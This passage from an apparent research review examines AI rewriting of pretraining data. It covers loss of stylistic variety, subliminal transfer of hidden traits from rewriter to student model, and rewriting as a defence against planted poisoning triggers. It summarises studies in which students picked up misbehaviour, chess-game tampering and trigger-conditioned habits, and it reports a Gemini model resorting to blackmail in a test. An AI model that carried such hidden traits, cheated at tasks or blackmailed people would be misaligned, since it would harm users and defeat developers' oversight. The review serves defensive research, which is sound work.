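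G-Vendi, from Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, uses gradients instead of embeddings. A document's gradient is the list of small parameter changes that would make a model better at predicting it. If two documents have similar gradients, a model learns much the same thing from both. Jung and colleagues compute the gradients with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, compress each one to 1,024 numbers, and scale it to length 1. For n documents with gradients g₁ to gₙ, they build a table K with entries Kᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ / n and find its eigenvalues λᵢ, which show how the gradients spread over different directions. The score is

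G-Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the gradients are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If four documents have gradients at right angles to each other, all four eigenvalues are ¼ and the score is 4. The score is therefore the effective number of distinct gradient directions among the documents.

To test G-Vendi, Jung and colleagues fine-tuned small models on hundreds of synthetic datasets and tested them on unfamiliar benchmarks. For mathematics, at 100,000 examples per dataset, the rank correlation with model performance was 0.90 for G-Vendi, 0.75 for embedding spread and 0.74 for a measure based on two-word sequences. They also built one set of problems with many kinds of reasoning but few topics, and another with the reverse. Models trained on the set with many topics did much worse (38.2 against 54.8). Embedding spread was higher for that set (24.5 against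 22.0), while G-Vendi was correctly higher for the set with many kinds of reasoning.

### Evidence of a shared style

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on style, though it did not test rewriting for safety. Van Nuenen gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 personal stories from oral histories, Reddit and similar sources, averaging 244 words. Each model worked under three prompts, which asked it to improve the story, only rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

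Van Nuenen tracked 13 markers of style. When prompted to improve the story, all three models moved each marker in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. Lexical diversity increased by 53%, so a developer who checked only that measure would have concluded that the texts were becoming more varied. Words such as "because" became rarer and abstract nouns such as "realization" more common, which suggests that the rewritten narrators explained less and drew more general conclusions.

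Removing the word "improve" from the prompt made almost no difference. The voice-preserving prompt reduced the average effect by 32% without reversing the overall pattern. Only contractions and sentence length changed direction, and only for GPT-5.4 and Claude. The voice-preserving prompt was better at preventing additions than deletions, cutting the increase in emotion words by roughly half but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

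A rewriter can shift every story in the same direction without reducing variety. If it added five commas to every story, the average would rise but the stories would differ as much as before. Van Nuenen therefore also compared the variance of 58 features before and after rewriting.

| Rewriter | Average change in the 13 markers, in standard deviations | Same, with voice-preserving prompt | Features with lower variance | Rewrites matched to the right source |
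|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 60% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 78% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 74% | 1.0% |

For Claude, the median reduction in variance was 26%, but the average distance of its rewrites from their common centre fell by only 9%. The stories had changed a lot in style and become somewhat more alike. The texts furthest from standard prose changed most. Contractions fell sharply in transcripts of speech but hardly at all in recollections that were already formal, as one would expect if the rewriters moved every text towards one register.

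The last column of the table comes from a test in which software compared each rewrite with all 300 sources and picked the closest in style. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The low scores overstate the loss of variety, because if every rewrite had shifted in style by the same amount, the closest original would often be the wrong one even though the stories were still as varied as before.

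The rewrites were also more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model, despite their richer vocabulary. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaMA, which generates text token by token. Its rephrasings were far more predictable than the originals, and their sentence lengths were more even. In rephrasings by LLaDA, a diffusion model that refines a whole passage in several steps, sentence lengths were similarly even, but more of the original wording remained. Some of the effect may therefore depend on the type of model.

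Besides sometimes changing the conclusions of the student essays on self-driving cars, models changed the essays in similar ways. Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding for each draft and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. Students' revisions of their own essays moved the points a short way in various directions. When a model revised the same essays, the points moved much further, mostly in the same direction, into an area that contained no human-written essay. This happened even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, and with several embedding models.

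The models also changed the words more than the students did. On a standard measure of difference in word frequencies, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, although it changed the essays' meaning less than the other two models. Like van Nuenen's markers, the map is better evidence that the essays shifted than that they became more alike, because essays that all move by the same amount stay equally far apart.

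### Repeated templates in pretraining data

Rewriters can also reuse whole phrases. While developing FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematical word problems from each of two rewriters of similar size. Of Qwen 3's outputs, 115 began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Every Qwen 3 output had a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites still scored higher, averaging 16.55 across four prompts compared with 14.49 for Qwen 3.

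Niklaus and colleagues blame "template collapse", in which a very consistent rewriter produces data too uniform for a model to learn much from. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks, and most of its advantage came from reading comprehension. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked each output against the instructions would have favoured the worse rewriter.

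Counts of distinct two-word sequences also show some loss of variety. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to identify the purpose of each web page and then write an improved version. In samples of equal length, filtered web text had the largest number of distinct two-word sequences, closely followed by the improved pages. Three kinds of rewrite from Nemotron-CC (Wikipedia-style rephrasings, extracted facts, and questions and answers) had slightly fewer.

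Nguyen and colleagues let the rewriter fill gaps and expand on points, and their rewrites were less similar in meaning to the originals than the Wikipedia-style versions were. Part of the variety in their rewrites therefore came from the rewriter rather than the web. The Wikipedia-style rephrasings are the closer comparison for safety rewriting, which should preserve what the source says. Most of these rephrasings formed a separate cluster from ordinary web text on a map of embeddings.

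### Evidence that variety survives

Jiang and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion with their detoxified 4chan posts. They took 10,000 examples each from the original posts, the rewritten posts and the harmless exchanges that Gemini had generated without sources. They used ROUGE-2 to measure the average overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of texts.

| Dataset | Mean pairwise ROUGE-2 (lower means more varied) |
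|---|---|
| Original 4chan posts | 0.0037 |
| Rewritten 4chan posts | 0.0038 |
| Exchanges generated without sources | 0.012 |

For texts of 30 words, 0.0037 means one shared two-word sequence in about every nine pairs, and 0.012 means one in every three. The score should have risen if the rewriter had put the same stock phrases into most posts. It did not, which is good evidence against widespread templates. On a map of embeddings, the generated exchanges formed a separate group with several dense clumps, while the rewritten posts had none.

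These results are compatible with van Nuenen's because the two studies measured different things. The 4chan posts came from 100,000 threads, so they covered very different subjects. A rewriter that keeps each post's subject preserves most of the variety measured by ROUGE-2 and embeddings. It could still expand contractions and make punctuation and sentences more uniform in every post with hardly any effect on either measure. Jiang and colleagues didn't count such markers, so they may have missed a convergence in style.

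The student essays were all about self-driving cars, so their embeddings could differ only in argument and expression, which made the models' influence much easier to see. The prompts also differed, since Jiang and colleagues told the rewriter to keep each post's colloquial flavour, while van Nuenen's main prompt was only to improve the text and preserve its meaning. Overall, the evidence suggests that rewriting preserves variety of subject much better than variety of style. A developer could test this by counting van Nuenen's 13 markers in a detoxified corpus and its source.

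### Why rewriters start from a narrow range

A rewriter has to follow instructions, so developers normally use a model that has had post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to give helpful answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes post-training as the most consistently identified cause of uniform model output. But machine translation systems favored common forms before chatbots existed. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) recalls that systems translating "president" into French chose the masculine form disproportionately often over the feminine "présidente".

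In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, and measured the distance between the answers' embeddings. The finished Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and the Think model, which reasons before it answers, kept 38%. Sixteen answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 different ones, and 16 from a finished model to about 1.8. Lexical diversity mostly held steady or rose, because the finished models worded nearly the same answer in different ways.

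The training data seems to matter a lot. The Think model lost 62% of its diversity when it was fine-tuned on answers from only two teacher models. Fine-tuning that model further on a wider range of sources, the first step towards the Instruct model, recovered a median of 40% of the loss. Training on preferences between answers then removed much of the recovered diversity. Versions that skipped fine-tuning and preference training and learned only from rewards kept 93% of their diversity on average. Turning off the Think model's reasoning didn't restore any diversity, so a developer can't fix the problem by changing how the model answers.

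Some of this loss of variety is welcome, since post-training removes wrong answers along with unusual ones. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a programming test.

These figures describe variance within a single source. They explain why a rewriter produces similar versions when it runs repeatedly on one document, but they don't show how well it preserves the differences between documents. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on that question by Robert Kirk and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety across different inputs too.

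### Several prompts

Using several prompts is the simplest remedy, and the SafeWeb pipeline already does this by choosing among 12 formats at random. In the sentence-length example, suppose a developer uses two prompts equally often, and one produces sentences 12 words longer than the other. This adds 36 to the variance, bringing the total to 39.5, almost the original 40. But the between-source variance stays as low as before, because whether a post has long sentences now depends mostly on which prompt the software picked. A student model therefore can't learn who writes long sentences or when.

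Variety seems to improve benchmark scores, whatever its origin. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI team, 2025) compared the team's BeyondWeb system with simpler kinds of rewriting. The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic.

| Synthetic part of the training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
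| None (web text only) | 56.6% |
| Web pages rewritten only as questions and answers | 58.4% |
| Nemotron-CC rewrites in several formats | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb rewrites in a wider range of formats and styles | 63.7% |

The benefit of the question-and-answer data levelled off as training continued, while BeyondWeb's lead over plain web text kept growing. The DatologyAI team attributes this difference to the variety of BeyondWeb's rewrites. But the datasets also used different source pages, and BeyondWeb's came from a carefully selected subset, so variety may explain only part of the gap.

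Another option is to generate more rewrites than needed and keep the unusual ones. Jung and colleagues did something similar for mathematics problems. They grouped existing problems by gradient, generated new ones, and kept only those that fell into groups with few problems. Scores kept rising past 100,000 examples, the point at which scores from ordinary generation levelled off. Safety rewriting would need a separate check on fidelity, because a rewrite can be unusual simply by being wrong.

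### Several rewriters

A developer could also divide the rewriting among several models. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions and scored how similar the models were on each feature. A score of 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs. Embedding similarity scored 0.91, but lexical diversity scored 0.33, opening phrases 0.12 and closing phrases 0.10. Mixing rewriters should therefore reduce repeated openings and endings, but add much less variety in content.

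The case for mixing rewriters may be getting stronger. Across five families of open models released between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. A corpus rewritten by a single 2026 model could therefore be more uniform than one rewritten by a 2024 model, but a corpus rewritten by a mixture of 2026 models could be more varied. These results come from answers to questions, and rewrites may behave differently. Van Nuenen's three models came from different companies but all shifted every marker in the same direction, so mixing their rewrites would not restore the contractions they remove.

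The DatologyAI team tested four rewriters, one at a time. Student models trained on each rewriter's output scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, so developers could probably combine the rewriters without lowering benchmark scores. The team did not test whether a combination would do better than the best single rewriter.

### Mixing in original text

Adding original text to the rewritten corpus is the best-supported remedy for lost variety. Niklaus and colleagues trained some student models on rewrites alone and others on an equal mix of rewrites and web text.

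| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Most of the improvement was on tests of everyday language and common sense. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with a 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 0.317 when trained on rewrites alone, 0.362 on filtered web text and 0.375 on a mix with 60% web text.

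The effect on variety follows from a formula. If a share λ of the corpus is rewritten, with mean μ₁ and variance V₁, and the rest has mean μ₂ and variance V₂, the variance of the mixture is

λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂ + λ(1 − λ)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

In the sentence-length example, the rewrites have a mean of 17.5 and a variance of 3.5. Mixing them equally with text like the originals, which have a mean of 16 and a variance of 40, gives a variance of about 22 and so restores slightly more than half of the lost variance.

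Safety rewriting can mix in only unflagged originals, so variety recovers unevenly. The corpus as a whole may regain its range of sentence lengths, but documents on flagged subjects still have a variance of 3.5. A student model would then train on many ways of writing about gardening but a single, even style for racism, war or self-harm. An average over the whole corpus would hide this, so a developer needs to measure variety separately within flagged subjects.

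## Hidden traits passed on by the rewriting model

A rewriting model can pass a trait to a model trained on its output, even when the text doesn't express that trait. This is called subliminal learning. Suppose a rewriter that prefers dolphins accurately paraphrases sentences about software, without mentioning animals. A model trained on thousands of these paraphrases may start to name dolphins as its favourite animal. If harmful traits can pass in the same way, a developer could read every document in a rewritten corpus and still miss the problem.

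### The first demonstration

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through training data that does not mention the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes their experiments. The researchers used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Traits also passed through code and worked maths solutions. When the teacher was a model fine-tuned to misbehave across many subjects, the student picked up the misbehaviour from numbers alone, even after the researchers filtered out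 numbers with negative associations.

The effect depended on a shared base model, the pretrained model from which both teacher and student derive. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates it, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

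A simplified version of the argument fits in a few lines. Teacher and student start from the same parameters, and further training has moved the teacher's by a small amount d. For a given text, let J be the matrix that records how much each of the model's outputs changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

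d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The argument fails if the student has a different starting point, because its J is then different. Even with a shared starting point, the argument covers only one small step, and only a teacher whose parameters have changed, not one that merely has a system prompt. It also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait.

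### The paraphrase experiment

A model that rewrites text has much less freedom than one that makes up numbers, because the source text determines the content. Gisler and colleagues tested whether wording alone can pass on a trait. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the source text in three sets of 1,000 sentences. One set avoided animals and covered subjects such as microscopes and software updates. The other two disparaged dolphins or eagles, for instance by calling a dolphin's appearance bloated and displeasing. The teacher was told in its system prompt that it loved a particular animal and should imbue its answers with that love, while a neutral teacher had no system prompt. Both received an instruction that included the line "You are a lens, not a filter" and strictly required them to paraphrase each sentence faithfully,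 preserve its intent and output nothing else.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the fidelity of every paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed refusals, comments about the task and odd characters, along with any mention of the animal or related keywords in the set that was supposed to avoid animals. For dolphins and eagles, a second judge, GPT-5-mini, then rescored samples of the paraphrases and rejected only about 2% of those the first judge had accepted. The researchers had instructed it to check the paraphrases of disparaging sentences for softened or reversed criticism. They read the paraphrases it flagged and found seven such cases for dolphins and two for eagles, or 0.3% and 0.1% of the accepted samples.

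Each student trained on 10,000 pairs of prompts and paraphrases, so most sources appeared in about ten versions. The researchers then asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the animal than a student trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases.

| Animal | Gain from unrelated text | p-value | Gain from text disparaging the animal |
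|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | < 0.001 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | < 0.001 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 | 0.131 | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 | 0.002 | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 | 0.026 | – |

Frequent mentions of dolphins can't explain the result for the disparaging text. A student trained on the neutral teacher's versions of the same insults named dolphins 34.4% of the time, little more than the untrained model (31.8%). The experiment shows that hostile content doesn't cancel the effect. However, the insults didn't make dolphins less popular on their own, so stronger opposing training might still cancel it.

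The p-values reflect variation between questions, not between repeated runs of the whole experiment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that regenerating the data with a different random seed changes the strength of the effect much more than repeating the training does. The small gains for elephants and wolves could therefore disappear in another run. The results for dolphins and eagles are more reliable because each appeared with two separate sets of sentences.

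Only language models and keyword lists, not human raters, checked the fidelity of the full dataset. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that subtle differences in meaning may remain. They looked for words that the biased teacher used unusually often. "Wave" appeared five times in the paraphrases from the dolphin teacher and once in the neutral ones, always in an appropriate context. Four extra uses in 10,000 samples are unlikely to matter. The experiment also covered only one model and harmless preferences.

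### The steering-vector account

If the words don't refer to dolphins, the student must be learning something else from them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mainly learns a steering vector. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that can be added to the activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction, for example towards talking about cats.

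To find the vector in the teacher, Blank and colleagues averaged the difference that the biased system prompt makes to the activations h over many ordinary requests x:

v(teacher) = average of [h(biased prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The student's vector is the average difference that fine-tuning makes, with a neutral prompt in both cases:

v(student) = average of [h(after training, x) − h(before training, x)]

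The teacher's and student's vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions as the student trained on number sequences. For a control student trained on unbiased numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions. To test whether the vectors cause the transfer, the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher generated numbers, and the student acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector without a biased prompt produced numbers that passed the preference on. In the trained student, undoing the change along its own vector removed more than half of the effect, so something else may account for the rest.

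This account explains how harmless text can carry a preference. Adding a "cat" vector to a model makes it mention cats more often, but also slightly changes many unrelated choices in ways specific to that model. Filtering out the mentions of cats leaves those other changes in the text. A student model with the same internal structure can reproduce them most easily by learning the vector, so it also picks up the preference for cats.

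It also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best were mostly those that a steering vector could produce directly in the original model. Preferences for four animals for which steering had no effect didn't transfer at all. Something similar may explain why the preference for dolphins transferred so much better than the one for owls in GPT-4.1 nano, but outside researchers can't inspect that model's activations to check.

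In June 2026 Blank and colleagues replicated the paraphrase effect in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. A teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased a standard set of instructions and answers and was told to preserve the content. The data still passed on the preference after keyword and model-based filtering, and one vector again accounted for most of the effect. Egan and colleagues found transfer through summaries of news stories, which are also constrained by a source text. The results varied widely. A student trained on summaries from a teacher that preferred whales named whales almost every time, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

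A single steering vector doesn't seem to explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in phrases and trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while steering with the best vector they could construct for the task reached only 48.8%. The teacher's training had not included phrases with more than ten of the target letter. On those phrases, the student was right 11.1% of the time, and steering with the vector never produced a correct answer.

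More worryingly, students can also pick up traits that the teacher shows only under certain conditions. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. Training on number sequences also passed on a tendency to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Students attempted this in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

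In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the one token the teacher output. A student trained on a rewritten corpus learns only from the output tokens. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student this way, the French habit first appeared after about 3.4 million examples, which is a lot of data for fine-tuning but little for a web corpus. The habit peaked at 17.0%.

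### Why pretraining may be different

Most of the evidence comes from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the model's original weights W₀ unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights, although students sometimes learned a weak version of the steering vector. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear which kind of training produced the dolphin result.

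How strongly the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt to train a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. The student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%. Web documents don't come with a fixed prompt, so a student pretrained on rewrites might not link the trait to one. But a developer who fine-tunes and deploys a model with the same standard prompt creates the conditions in which the effect was strongest.

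In pretraining from scratch, the student starts from random weights, so it doesn't share a base model with a finished rewriter, and the theorem doesn't apply. Midtraining and fine-tuning carry more risk because a developer may well use one version of a model to rewrite data for another.

### Choosing an unrelated rewriter

A developer could avoid that risk by choosing a rewriter from a different model family. The evidence supports this for traits carried by meaningless or narrow data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on unrelated answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher. The Nemotron model's letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. It was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

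The steering-vector account also explains this result. Blank and colleagues measured whether adding a vector for a trait helps a model predict text from a teacher with that trait. The vectors generally helped with text from the same model, helped much less with text from another model family, and sometimes made prediction worse. But they helped in every test between two versions of Olmo 3. A rewriter with a different name or from a different company should therefore count as unrelated only if its base model was pretrained separately.

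However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a planted sentiment can pass between model families through ordinary-looking answers, and that paraphrasing by another model weakens it but doesn't remove it. According to Gisler and colleagues, the text in earlier work by the same group still contained associations with the trait after filtering. If so, the students may have learned from faint clues that any model can pick up, rather than from patterns specific to the teacher.

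The distinction offers developers limited reassurance, because the trait passes either way. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that traits can transfer across models when the requests cover a broad range of subjects, and web corpora are very broad. But a faithful rewriter has less room than a model answering open questions to reveal a trait through its choice of examples, emphasis or associations. Using a rewriter unrelated to the student should reduce the risk of hidden transfer, but it would not protect the student from traits revealed in these ways.

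### Replacing a teacher's answers

Deleting the documents in which a trait is most visible may not work either. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined why filtering data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often leaves unwanted behaviour in place. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on different teachers' answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, then looked for three traits of the finished Gemini model. The finished model sometimes denies that the year is 2026, resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, and expresses distress when users repeatedly say that it is wrong.

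Blackmail and confusion about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared when other companies' models wrote them. The researchers then traced the date confusion to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and the blackmail to the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

| Change to the responsible prompts | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|
| Replace Gemini's answers with Olmo's original training answers | Trait disappeared |
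| Delete the prompts and their answers | Almost none |
| Use Gemini's answers here and Olmo's everywhere else | Trait appeared |

Deleting the prompts probably failed because the remaining Gemini answers also pointed towards the trait, and nothing in the data showed a different way to behave. The replacement answers did show one. Blackmail increased even when Gemini's answers replaced the ones from Olmo's data for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the source of the answers.

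Google DeepMind sees these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different initial weights. The students were also less confused about the date than their teachers but more likely to blackmail. The researchers suggest that the filters may have missed mild examples of the traits, or that the model inferred from many small signs what kind of assistant it should be.

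These teachers wrote free answers, which left more room for their habits to show than rewriting would. Still, if a developer finds an unwanted trait in a rewriter, discarding the rewrites that show it most clearly may not be enough. Having a different model rewrite the same sources is more likely to help.

### Removing planted triggers

Rewriting can also remove hidden influences. An attacker may plant poisoned examples in a dataset so that a model trained on it misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Rewording the examples before training may break the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

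Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this defence in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. Their method, open-book benign rewriting (OBBR), finds harmless examples similar to each training document and shows them to the rewriter to illustrate safe text. They fine-tuned four language models on data poisoned in five ways. The attack success rate here is the share of trigger-containing prompts that produced a harmful answer.

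| Treatment of the poisoned data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction | 40.2% |
| OBBR | 30.7% |

Even a simple paraphrase removed almost half of the problem, and in one timed comparison OBBR added only 38.5% to the total time. Every test used the same 8-billion-parameter rewriter, so another might do better or worse. A rate of 30.7% is still high, so rewriting can't replace other defences.

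This is consistent with the result of Draganov and colleagues, whose planted sentiment survived paraphrasing. Paraphrasing can easily disrupt a trigger that depends on exact wording, but a sentiment spread over thousands of answers may survive in their content and framing. Rewriting weakens hidden patterns left by the original writers, including attackers, but adds the rewriter's own to every document. This is worthwhile if the developer has better reason to trust the rewriter than the web.

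### Looking for a trait in the data

Checks that compare a rewrite with its source for fidelity can't find a trait that leaves the meaning intact. Hu and colleagues instead try to recover the teacher's hidden system prompt from the data. If s* is the true prompt and s is a guess, the average loss, which measures how badly a model with prompt s predicts the teacher's answers, is

L(s) = average of [H(p(·|x, s*)) + KL(p(·|x, s*) ‖ p(·|x, s))]

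The first term, the randomness of the teacher's answers, doesn't depend on the guessed prompt. The second measures how much the answers under the guessed prompt differ from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. The true prompt therefore gives the lowest possible loss, and a search for prompts with low loss should lead towards it.

In 18 of 20 trials on number sequences, the search produced a readable prompt that named the right animal. It sometimes succeeded even with data that had not changed the student's preferences. When the researchers trained students on that data differently, for instance by updating only the part of the model that represents individual tokens, the students did pick up the preference. A dataset that leaves one student's preferences unchanged may therefore still affect another student.

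The method needs access to the model that produced the data, and it was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. A rewriter's unwanted traits would usually come from its training, so there may be no short prompt to find.

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student by fine-tuning one model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and comparing the resulting parameter changes. Skills vary from dataset to dataset, but a hidden trait should cause a similar change each time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, which favours consistent changes over large ones. Removing this direction suppressed animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with almost no loss of skill. Exaggerating it made the model bring up the animal in answers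 to unrelated questions, so a researcher could identify a trait without knowing what to look for.

A developer could apply this method to a rewritten corpus by splitting the corpus by subject. But rewriters also have a consistent style, so the most consistent change might be a shift toward tidier sentences, which could hide a harmful trait.

### When a safety rewriter could pass on a harmful trait

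A rewriter can pass on a harmful trait only if the trait affects its wording even while it follows instructions to paraphrase faithfully. Both paraphrase experiments prompted the teachers to fill their answers with love for an animal. A real rewriter would have no such prompt, and a trait from its training might have little effect on how it words a post about trams. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with misbehaving teachers, a trained-in trait did affect number sequences, but neither paraphrase experiment used a harmful trait.

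The student must also be able to pick up the trait, which is most likely when it shares a base model with the rewriter and is trained with LoRA. The critique-and-revise loop comes closest to these conditions when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own revised answers. A model pretrained from scratch on rewrites from another model family is much further from these conditions, and any transfer would probably depend on clues that different models interpret in the same way.

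Finally, the trait has to survive dilution and later training. In the dolphin experiment, every training example came from the biased teacher, whereas a developer who rewrites only flagged documents mixes them with a much larger amount of ordinary text. That should weaken the signal, but the corpus may contain millions of rewrites, and the French habit emerged only after millions of examples. None of these experiments shows whether the number of rewrites would make up for the dilution.

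None of these studies pretrained a model on a rewritten web corpus either, or gave a biased rewriter the kind of text that safety rewriting usually handles, such as slurs, threats and dangerous instructions. A direct test would use two copies of one rewriter, identical except that one has a known harmful trait. Both would rewrite the same flagged documents, and the rewrites would pass through the same filters and be mixed into the same ordinary text. Researchers could then train related and unrelated student models on each version, once with LoRA and once by updating all weights, and measure how often the trait appears.

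## Repeated rewriting and model collapse

A document can pass through a rewriter more than once. This happens by design in a critique-and-revise loop, and it also happens when a developer trains a new model on rewritten text and then uses that model to rewrite the next corpus. The risk depends on which step repeats, though people often use "model collapse" for any damage from synthetic data.

In a single pass, a rewriter processes each source once and a student model trains on the result. When a fixed rewriter is used repeatedly, it rewrites its own output, and no model trains on the text between rounds. In a series of models, each model trains on text from the previous one and then produces text for the next. Only this last setup can lead to model collapse in the original sense, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023 and again in *Nature* in 2024.

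### A single pass

Training just once on synthetic data can put a floor under a model's error. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose that real examples follow the weights w, synthetic examples follow slightly different weights w + δ, and a share p of the training examples is synthetic. With plenty of data, the best fit is a compromise:

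(1 − p)w + p(w + δ) = w + pδ

The squared error on real data then can't fall below about p²|δ|², no matter how much more of the same mixture the developer adds. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that a synthetic share as low as 1% can stop larger training sets from improving a model. But the effect can be small, since the floor at 1% is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone.

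The argument holds only if the synthetic examples are wrong in a consistent direction, since random errors average out as the dataset grows. A rewriter can easily make consistent errors, for instance by softening every complaint.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens, mixing human-written text with Cosmopedia, a dataset that a model generated from prompts. As the synthetic share rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, perplexity on Wikipedia text worsened from 24.3 to 25.9, 27.6, 30.7 and finally 46.1. Most of the increase came from removing the last quarter of human text. Average accuracy on seven standard tasks hardly changed (41.7% with human text alone, 40.3% with synthetic text alone), so a developer who looked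 only at those tasks would have missed most of the difference.

Rewritten text seems to do less harm than newly generated text such as Cosmopedia. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the two kinds by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model both to rephrase unfiltered web pages and to write new textbooks from outlines.

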